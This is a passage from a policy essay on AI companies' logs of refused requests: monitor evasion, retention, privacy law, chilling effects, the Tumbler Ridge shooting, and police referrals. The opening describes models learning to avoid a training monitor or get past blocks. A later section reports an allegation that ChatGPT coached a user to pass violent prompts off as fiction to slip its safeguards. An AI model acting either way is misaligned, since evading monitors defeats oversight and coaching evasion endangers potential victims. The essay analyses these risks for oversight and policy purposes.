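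Developers can create the same pressure by accident. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several reasons why a model's reasoning may become harder to monitor, including length penalties that encourage it to write less and indirect pressure from other stages of training. A record of blocks could have this effect too. If an agent gets around a block and finishes the task, and the developer then trains it on that session as an example of success, the agent learns to get past blocks.

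Developers should still fix known faults. Training the missing ability, as OpenAI did with memory for instructions, is safer than penalising the flag. The developer can also keep a second monitor that plays no part in training. If the first monitor's flags fall by 90% and the second's barely change, the model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor. The comparison works only if the two monitors detect different signs, since a model that has learned to avoid one may also avoid a close copy of it.

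## What does keeping records of refused requests cost in privacy?

Unlike a record of a blocked action, which mostly describes software, a record of a refused request describes a person. Nearly all the people in a refusal log have done nothing wrong, yet the log ties their most awkward questions to an account and marks them as suspicious. A company can reduce the harm considerably by storing less text, deleting it sooner or letting fewer people read it, but each of these makes some kinds of misuse harder to find.

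### What a refusal log contains

A full chat history is mostly recipes, homework and work emails. A refusal log leaves those out and keeps requests such as a question about how many sleeping pills are dangerous, a sexual story, a question about a drug dose, or a leaflet of invented claims about a politician. Anyone who read only the log would get a misleading picture of almost any user. Accounts usually have an email address and often a payment card, so the company can tell who made the requests.

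Each entry may also carry a label such as "violence" or "self-harm", which is often wrong about the person. In the hypothetical service with 10 million accounts, only one in 1,250 accounts with a refused request belonged to someone with a harmful plan.

The number of harmless people in the log grows the longer a company keeps the records. In that service, the model refuses 1% of harmless accounts each week. If those refusals were random across accounts, a 30-day log would include about 4% of all harmless accounts, and a two-year log would include about 65%. The real shares would be smaller, because a model tends to refuse the same people repeatedly.

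### How long companies keep conversations

Under the main companies' published rules, how long a company keeps a conversation depends on whether an automated system flagged it or a person reviewed it. The rules don't set a separate period for refused requests.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged, banned or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Europe | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI bans the content or account, with no stated limit |
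| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if necessary to prevent harm |
| Claude apps | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them |
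| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts up to 90 days |

The ChatGPT row comes from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), and the 55-day figure is from Google's *Additional usage policies*. Google keeps chats that a human reviewer has seen even if the user deletes their activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, also kept prompts for up to 30 days in early 2025, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025).

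Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* give the same retention limits for flagged chats from individuals and businesses. After two years, Anthropic may still hold a classifier score that marks a chat as a violation, but not the chat itself. Nobody, including the user, could then check whether the classifier was right.

These rules can treat two refusals that look identical differently. If Claude misreads a question about killing a frozen computer process and declines to answer, the exchange is an ordinary chat, which the user can delete. But if a classifier makes the same mistake and flags the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years.

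### Businesses that allow no retention

Businesses that can't let a supplier keep their data can ask for zero data retention, which means the AI company discards each prompt and answer after processing the request. OpenAI grants this to approved API customers. Anthropic offers it too, but may still keep flagged content for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Refused requests are among the most likely to be kept under this exception.

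Anthropic tightened its data retention rules when its models became more capable. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept all prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Google logs all traffic to these models on its cloud for up to 30 days.

Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced a different approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across a customer's requests, but OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Some of the text is still stored. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, the system encrypts the exchanges a classifier flags, plus a sample of others, and keeps them in the customer's own storage for 30 days.

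Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and flags go to them instead of to Anthropic's reviewers. While Anthropic rolls this out, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, according to *Covered Models*.

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child abuse, because US law requires it to report such material. If it needs to investigate a severe risk, it can also end zero retention for a customer's use of particular models after giving written notice. It may then keep and read what its classifiers flag.

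People with ordinary accounts can't get these arrangements. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's promise never covered consumer ChatGPT. A bank employee who asks about explosives at work may therefore have more privacy than someone who asks about an overdose at home.

### How a stored record can hurt someone

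People with permission to read a record might misuse it or be careless with it. Outside contractors review some Gemini chats. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts first, but that helps less if users mentioned their name or described their family. For the models with compulsory retention, Anthropic allows only a small set of approved reviewers to open conversations and records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. Employers may also have access, because the administrators of a business ChatGPT account can read its members' conversations. A manager could see an employee's refused question about depression or union organising.

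Outsiders can also get hold of records. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. A thief could find compromising material more easily in a refusal log than in ordinary chat logs, because the refused requests have already been separated from the rest.

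Governments can demand records as well. The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the others from its earlier half-yearly reports.

| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Non-content requests cover information such as a user's name, email address and payments, while content requests, such as search warrants, cover what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. It reports US national security demands separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for that half-year.

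These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but both non-content and content requests have grown about elevenfold in 18 months, compared with OpenAI's figures for late 2024. The reports don't show how many demands involved refused or flagged messages. A search warrant can only produce text that still exists, so deleting refused requests quickly protects people who aren't yet under investigation, but not people already under investigation. An agency can ask a company to preserve their account data while it obtains the legal papers. In the US, such a request can cover 90 days, according to Anthropic.

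Opponents in a lawsuit, such as a spouse in a custody case, may also try to get someone's chats. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything in a civil case, where legally possible and appropriate.

A court can order a company to keep records it has promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, including those of ordinary ChatGPT users, who had no part in the case. Enterprise customers and those with zero retention were unaffected. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep much of what it had already stored, and Wang later ordered it to give the publishers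 a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Although the order had nothing to do with misuse, it would also have required OpenAI to keep a log of refused requests.

The fourth risk is that the company finds another use for the records. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to use flagged conversations to train models that help enforce its rules, even though it did not otherwise train on users' chats. A newer version, which ConductAtlas captured in June 2026, also had exceptions to users' opt-outs from training. Training a classifier on real mistakes could reduce false flags, so this use may benefit users. But it means that the people whose questions looked worst have the least say over how their conversations are used. For its Gemini API, Google uses abuse logs only to enforce its policies and not for training.

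### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" as its basis for detecting abuse. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

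Preventing attacks easily passes the first test. The second, necessity, is harder to pass because a company must ask whether something less intrusive would work about as well. To find out whether its model refuses too many questions about song lyrics, it needs a count and perhaps an anonymous sample, not a list of who asked. It has a better argument for keeping the wording and the account when a request is about explosives, since reviewers couldn't judge the request without them. The third test concerns proportionality. A company can improve its position by restricting access or shortening retention, because both reduce what users stand to lose.

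The GDPR also lets a company keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. Companies with much the same purpose have chosen periods from 30 days to seven years, which suggests that at least some keep data longer than they need to, or not as long as would be useful.

Two other rules make refusal logs riskier than ordinary ones. Under the GDPR, a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify processing data about health, sex life, religion or political opinions. The GDPR also restricts processing data about criminal offences. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies nearly the same law, counts suspicions and allegations as such data, so a label like "planning violence" could fall under this rule. It's less clear how far the rule applies to a classifier's probability score.

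In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, Europe's highest court struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records didn't include what people had said, but they covered people with no connection to any crime. The ruling shows that a serious purpose doesn't automatically justify a log that covers everyone. But the case concerned a legal duty to keep data, so it doesn't settle what a company may choose to keep for its own safety work.

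The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, to be able to record events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

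A general chatbot isn't high-risk by default, so these duties don't require OpenAI to log what ChatGPT refuses. They could apply to a firm that builds a recruitment tool on the same model. Even then, the Act requires the firm to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, not necessarily the full text of every prompt. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have also had to track and report serious incidents, but a refusal that prevented harm isn't one.

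### Does being watched change what people ask?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects between January 2012 and August 2014. After the revelations, views fell by almost 30%, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Reading these articles was legal, and presumably the great majority of readers were not terrorists.

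Critics have questioned whether surveillance caused the drop. The available counts left out Wikipedia's mobile site, and readers were moving to phones at the time. Penney didn't find a similar drop in comparison groups of articles on other subjects, which makes the shift to phones a less likely explanation. The effect of news events is harder to rule out. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism just before the revelations, so some decline would have followed anyway. Surveillance plausibly reduced views, but the 30% estimate may well be too high.

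Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a smaller effect in Google searches. After the revelations, searches fell by a few per cent for terms that volunteers had rated as likely to get someone into trouble with the US government. Outside the US, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. People seem to have become more careful even about subjects that would not interest an intelligence agency.

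Whether people believe a person is listening also matters. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. Whether a person actually controlled it made no difference. Chatbot users who learn that a reviewer might read their conversation are in a similar position to those who believed a person was in control, though the interviewer in the study was visible and the reviewer isn't.

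There is less direct evidence about chatbots, and it comes mainly from interviews. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* and found that people weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, often with a mistaken idea of what happened to their data. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the US who had used general chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that health privacy law protected their conversations. These people were open because they misunderstood the rules, so their openness doesn't show that logging does little to discourage questions. A news story about a leaked log could quickly make them more guarded.

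### People who would stop seeking help

The strongest evidence about seeking help comes from medicine. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played 562 American high school students a recording of a visit to the doctor, and some versions included a promise of confidentiality. Among students who heard no promise, 39% were willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 46.5% among those who heard one. The share willing to return for another visit was 53% without a promise, 62% if the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions, and 72% if the doctor promised it without exceptions.

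AI companies can offer only the middle version. OpenAI has argued that conversations with AI should have the same level of protection as those with professionals, but it makes exceptions for automated monitoring and for human review of the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that being honest about such exceptions has a drawback, though the study measured only what students said they would do.

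Fear of being reported can deter even the people society most wants to reach. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) described a Maryland clinic that treated people who had sexually abused children. Before 1989, patients disclosed about 21 incidents a year. After the state began requiring psychiatrists to report such disclosures, the number fell to zero, and the clinic identified no more abused children than before. This was one clinic, and a legal duty to report threatens a patient much more than a stored chat does. But OpenAI's warnings about child abuse material are meant to steer people towards support, and people may ignore that advice if they think the company is building a case against them.

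Logging refused requests discourages harmless people as well as those planning harm, and there are far more harmless people. A company might want to discourage dangerous questions. If someone planning an attack stops asking, that is a benefit, although the company also loses a chance to notice them. But if logging put off one harmless user in a thousand from asking about suicide, drugs or a violent partner, it would affect 10,000 people in a service with ten million users, compared with 100 who had harmful plans. The company would have no record of the questions they didn't ask.

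### What a company can't find without a history

A company can detect some misuse only by comparing requests over time. Anthropic mentions attackers who try many near-copies of one prompt, and spying or extortion campaigns that spread the work over many requests. A company may also recognise a stolen account only because its activity suddenly changes. OpenAI accepts this, since its alternative to retention also depends on comparing related requests.

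A conversation history can also protect harmless users. Someone who asks one alarming question may have spent the previous hour discussing the plot of a novel, and a reviewer who can see that discussion is less likely to escalate the case. Deleting the conversation but keeping the flag would leave that user worse off.

This is a good argument for keeping some history, but it doesn't show how long to keep it. In the plan against Sanae Takaichi, about two weeks passed between ChatGPT's refusal and the request that revealed the campaign had gone ahead, so a 30-day log would have covered both. The suspicious scans at the Illinois supercomputing centre came about a month before the break-in, so they might have been deleted from a 30-day log by then. To judge whether two years is reasonable, an outsider would need to know how many cases depended on records more than a month old, which Anthropic's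 retention rules don't state.

### Keeping less

The least intrusive log is a count without names or text, such as "4,000 refusals about medicines this week". A company can use it to find out whether a new version of a model has become too cautious, but not to find a person or check whether the refusals were right. A count for each account can identify people whose requests are repeatedly refused, but it is personal data. Without the text, neither a reviewer nor the user can show that those refusals were mistakes.

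Storing a request as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) instead of as words protects privacy less than it appears to. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into text and recovered 92% of short passages word for word. A company should guard a database of embeddings almost as carefully as the requests themselves.

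A better compromise is to delete the record of a refused request quickly unless a second signal arrives, such as another refusal of a similar request. In the invented service, about 10% of harmless people who get one refusal go on to get a similar one, compared with about 71% of people with a harmful plan. If the company deleted each refusal after a week unless a similar one followed, it would keep the records of about 10,000 harmless accounts from each week instead of 100,000, but it would lose the records of 23 of the 80 refused planners. A planner could also avoid the rule by waiting eight days between attempts. For the few subjects where one request might be serious enough, the company would therefore need to wait longer before deleting records, or keep them without requiring a second signal.

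Other systems summarise what many users are doing without showing individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Anthropic. A model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar conversations, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few users, and analysts browse the remaining summaries. Anthropic used the system to find a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though each conversation looked fairly ordinary. The system also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had flagged harmless questions about fights in role-playing games.

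The threshold that protects privacy also hides rare cases. A lone person with a bomb plan would be in a group too small to appear, so Clio is better at finding common abuse and faulty filters than a single attacker. To ban the spammers, Anthropic's staff had to link the group back to particular accounts, so the method no longer hid the spammers' identities.

Restricting who can read the text preserves more of the evidence. This works well for stolen passwords, because a bank that receives the flag can ask its employee whether they sent the request. But if the customer is the one misusing the model, the flag goes to the people responsible for the misuse. In OpenAI's version, the company receives the category and severity of each alert, but its staff can't tell an attacker from a security tester from those alone unless the customer chooses to share the text. Microsoft warns customers who opt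 out of human review that detection "may be less accurate". The customer also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Telling people about a flag gives them a chance to correct it. In Europe they have a legal right to see their data, have mistakes corrected and object to how a company uses it. Many people use such rights when a company makes it easy. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, and OpenAI completed 739,248 of them at least in part. But deletion may not remove a flag, because OpenAI can keep content it has banned.

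Telling users they were flagged also has a drawback for the company, because an attacker who learns which request raised the flag can avoid it next time. The company could reduce that problem by naming only the general subject of the request, or by waiting to tell the user until any investigation is over. The great majority of flagged users aren't under investigation, so the company has no such reason to delay telling them, and they can't appeal a flag they don't know about.

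## When should an attempt be reported to the authorities?

A company should go to the police when someone who has read the conversation finds specific reasons to think the user may seriously hurt another person. A refusal or a classifier's flag isn't enough by itself, because nearly everyone who triggers one is harmless. The harder questions are how strong the reasons must be and whether the danger must also be imminent. In June 2025, OpenAI reported users only if the risk was both credible and imminent. It banned one account but didn't report the user because it judged that the case fell short of that standard. Eight months later, the account's holder killed eight people.

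### The Tumbler Ridge account

In the spring of 2025 a teenager in British Columbia told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass casualty attack. ChatGPT replied that violent thoughts without intention of acting on them were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. The exchange comes from complaints that victims' families filed against OpenAI. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaints at length.

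OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O’Leary (2026) wrote that the company closed the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

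OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame the global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies this, and denies that it was protecting its image or valuation. No court has ruled on these claims.

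After the ban, the teenager kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to avoid its safeguards. They also allege that ChatGPT's last message to her came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

On 10 February 2026 she killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the school in Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting. It found the second account only after the police had named her, and handed that over too.

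If a company bans a user who seems dangerous without telling anyone, it loses sight of the person, who can open another account, and nobody outside the company learns what happened. That is a good outcome if the user was only venting, but if they intended harm, the ban may remove the best source of further evidence.

### What ChatGPT refused

The flag in June 2025 came from OpenAI's scanning system, not from a refusal by ChatGPT. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI, in a court motion of 6 December 2026, said ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 prompts in this case and had produced over 500 messages urging professional help. The article doesn't break the refusals down by date or account, so it's unclear whether they contributed to the flag.

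If most of the 1,800 refusals came on the first account, a log of them would have added little. OpenAI had already found that account and a person had reviewed it, so better detection would not have changed the decision. If hundreds came on the second account, the log could have mattered a great deal. Even a crude rule, such as flagging three similar refusals in a week, might have led reviewers to that account, which OpenAI otherwise missed, and they could have compared it with the banned one. Spread evenly over the ten months before the attack, 1,800 refusals would be about six a day.

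In the most alarming exchanges made public, ChatGPT answered rather than refused. The teenager asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. ChatGPT allegedly told her, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." A log of refusals would have left this exchange out, even though she had named a target and stated her intention.

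If reviewers had that message in June 2025, their finding of no credible planning is hard to defend, but if she wrote it afterwards, on the second account, they can't be blamed for ignoring it. Johnson also describes a conversation six months before the attack, and therefore after the ban, about how people would remember her as a shooter.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria before the letter to Canada, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to have discussed a target, a method and a time for reviewers to find a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated detection thresholds.

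The rule OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The evidence needed to meet this standard has changed, but its wording barely has. An outsider can't tell how far the threshold has moved in practice, because reviewers could read "imminent" strictly or loosely.

OpenAI has also added a step between a ban and a call to the police. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there are guns in the house and can act the same evening. But the alert only goes to parents who had already linked their account to the teenager's, and the parent could be the intended victim.

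British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general complained that the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company also tried to keep the chats from the public. On 3 December a federal judge allowed most of them to be published, except for specific guidance on weapons and explosives. A hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss one of the families' lawsuits is due on 11 February 2027.

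### Two arrests

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, and wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not report how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how many it made in earlier quarters. Referrals probably rose after Tumbler Ridge, but confirming that would require the earlier figures.

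OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to the authorities, the farmer spent two months talking with ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

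His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the referral was seriously flawed. A message such as "yes, do that one" is unclear without the reply before it, and someone writing a crime story with a chatbot could appear to be planning a crime. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT refused, encouraged him or suggested the idea, though they might equally strengthen the case against him.

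Anthropic's report to police in Florida led to an arrest within days. In *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Constantin (2026) describes how a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them and alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She later said she used AI like a "diary".

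By 30 September prosecutors had charged the user with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that this is a second-degree felony in Florida. Her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, was set for 2 November. The Florida statute applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. She may have thought that nobody would read her message, which reached a person through Anthropic's own review. A court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot counts as a threat.

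An armed person who names a target is a much better candidate for referral than someone whose question a model refused. Still, neither arrest shows that a referral prevented an attack. The woman may have been writing in anger, and the farmer denies guilt. To show how accurate the 200 referrals were, OpenAI would have to follow them up with the police and publish the results, including the cases that police closed after speaking to the person at their door.

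### Whether the law requires a report

US federal law generally permits companies to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require them to look for such emergencies. The lawsuits seek to establish a duty through the courts. OpenAI is defending a similar case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

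The obvious precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 ruling by California's Supreme Court. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later did. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Unlike a therapist, who is trained and has met the patient, an AI company usually has only text to judge from. But it has every word of that text, and in the Tumbler Ridge case the company's staff had reviewed the account.

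The psychologist in *Tarasoff* reported his patient to campus police, who questioned the man, thought he seemed rational and let him go.

European law comes closer to a written duty to report. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The crime doesn't have to be imminent. But the article covers services that store information for their users, and it isn't settled how far a private chatbot conversation fits that description.

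### Banks and attempted transactions

Banks have had to report attempts for decades. In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect a crime, even if the transaction never went through. Suppose a customer brings in $12,000 in cash, hears that deposits above $10,000 trigger a routine report, and takes $3,000 back. The bank never accepts the full deposit, but the attempt to avoid the report is suspicious. The bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, and it must not tell the customer about it.

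The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. Police follow up few of them directly. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in the previous year. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further.

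The banks' lobby group has an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful, and counting follow-up calls misses other uses of the reports, such as when investigators search old ones once they have a suspect. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, an estimated 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A report that nobody reads when it arrives can therefore be useful years later, as the scans were at the Illinois supercomputing centre.

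### How penalties for silence produce useless reports

The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank can pay to monitor transactions and learn roughly how suspicious each one is. It then decides which to report, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction later shown to be money laundering, but it can't easily punish a bank for reporting a harmless one, because the bank's suspicion is a matter of judgement.

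In a simplified model, the bank files a report when p × F is greater than c, where p is the probability that a transaction is laundering, F is the expected fine for not reporting laundering, and c is the cost of filing. It therefore reports every transaction for which p is above c/F.

Suppose filing a report costs $100 and the bank handles a million transactions. Of these, 1,000 look very suspicious, and 20% of those are laundering. Another 49,000 look slightly odd, and 0.5% of those are laundering. Of the remaining 950,000, 0.02% are laundering. The police have time to investigate 1,000 reports, which they choose at random from those filed.

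| Expected fine for silence | Bank files above this probability | Reports filed | Share that are laundering | Laundering cases among 1,000 investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 25% | 0 | None filed | 0 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 200 |
| $50,000 | 0.2% | 50,000 | 1 in 112 | 9 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,575 | Fewer than 1 |

Some penalty is necessary, because without one the bank reports nothing. Beyond a certain point, a larger fine makes the bank report more laundering, but the police find less of it. In the last row, the bank reports every transaction, so the police learn no more than if it reported none. The bank also has no reason to pay for monitoring, since it will file a report whatever it finds.

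Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $400 would raise the cost of filing to $500. With an expected fine of $50,000, the bank would again report only transactions with more than a 1% chance of being money laundering. As evidence for the model, Takáts cited the United States, where fines and reports had both increased while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This is weak support, because prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases in those years, particularly after September 2001.

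Real reports also carry more information than those in the model. A bank describes what it saw, and the police can read that description or filter reports by amount instead of choosing at random. The model is least convincing for a database that investigators search later, because an extra report does little harm there if nobody has to read it. It fits police referrals about violence much better, because someone has to deal with each referral when it arrives, and each empty one takes an officer away from other work.

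AI companies are now in a position partly like the bank's. A company that stays silent before a shooting can expect lawsuits and a summons from ministers, but if it sends police to an innocent user, it will usually anger only that person, who may never learn why the police came. If legislators also fine companies for failing to make reports but don't penalize useless ones, the companies' safest course will be to report far more people than the police can assess.

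### Reports of child abuse material

OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for such reports, and passes them to the police. The total was up 69% from 75,027 in the same period a year earlier. It works out to about 700 reports a day, compared with roughly two referrals a day for violence.

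The figure counts reports, not offenders. OpenAI explained in its 2025 report that it may file several reports about one user or one image, for example when the same image turns up in different accounts. The figure also includes supplemental reports, which add information about especially serious cases. OpenAI has said that it reports requests for such material as well as uploads, so some of these reports probably concern requests that ChatGPT refused, though the totals don't show how many.

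US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it. Since 2024, a large service can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report and up to $1 million for a later one. As in Takáts's model, the law penalizes services for failing to report but not for filing useless reports.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people at technology companies, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Officers said they had too many reports and could not tell which to investigate first. Two reports could look much the same, even if one would lead to a man who was abusing a child and the other to someone who had shared an illegal image as a tasteless joke. Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest ranged from about 5%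 to 8%.

Part of the trouble was that companies often left out details about the suspect or did not mark an image as a widely shared meme. Another part was legal. If a company's software had matched a file but no employee had looked at it, NCMEC generally couldn't open it either, and the police might need a warrant to do so. A few minutes of human review at the company could save an officer days. The researchers also found that NCMEC struggled to hire and keep the engineers it needed to sort the reports better.

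Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. The great majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected child sexual abuse material in data gathered for AI training. NCMEC considered Amazon's reports impossible to act on because the company did not say where the images came from.

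A low threshold for reporting is easier to justify for child abuse images than for violent talk. Abuse images are easier for a reviewer to judge, are illegal to possess, and may show a child who needs rescuing now, whereas a sentence about shooting people is often legal. Reports of abuse images have overwhelmed the police even though they are the stronger evidence, so there is little reason to think the police could cope with reports on every flagged conversation about violence.

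### Explosive ingredients

The closest legal parallel to reporting a refused request may be an EU regulation on chemicals that can be used to make explosives, which has applied since February 2021. A shop or online marketplace that finds an attempted purchase suspicious must report it within 24 hours, whether or not it refuses the sale. An attempt may be suspicious if, for example, the customer can't explain what the chemical is for or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

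Reporting suspicious chemical orders can work well. In a 2011 case in Texas, a chemical supplier became suspicious of a student's $435 order for phenol and told the FBI. Agents found that he had been collecting bomb ingredients and researching targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. But very few private individuals order concentrated phenol, whereas a great many people ask chatbots about explosives out of curiosity. The order also required money and a delivery address, which a chatbot question doesn't, so the success of the rule for chemicals doesn't carry over to refused questions.

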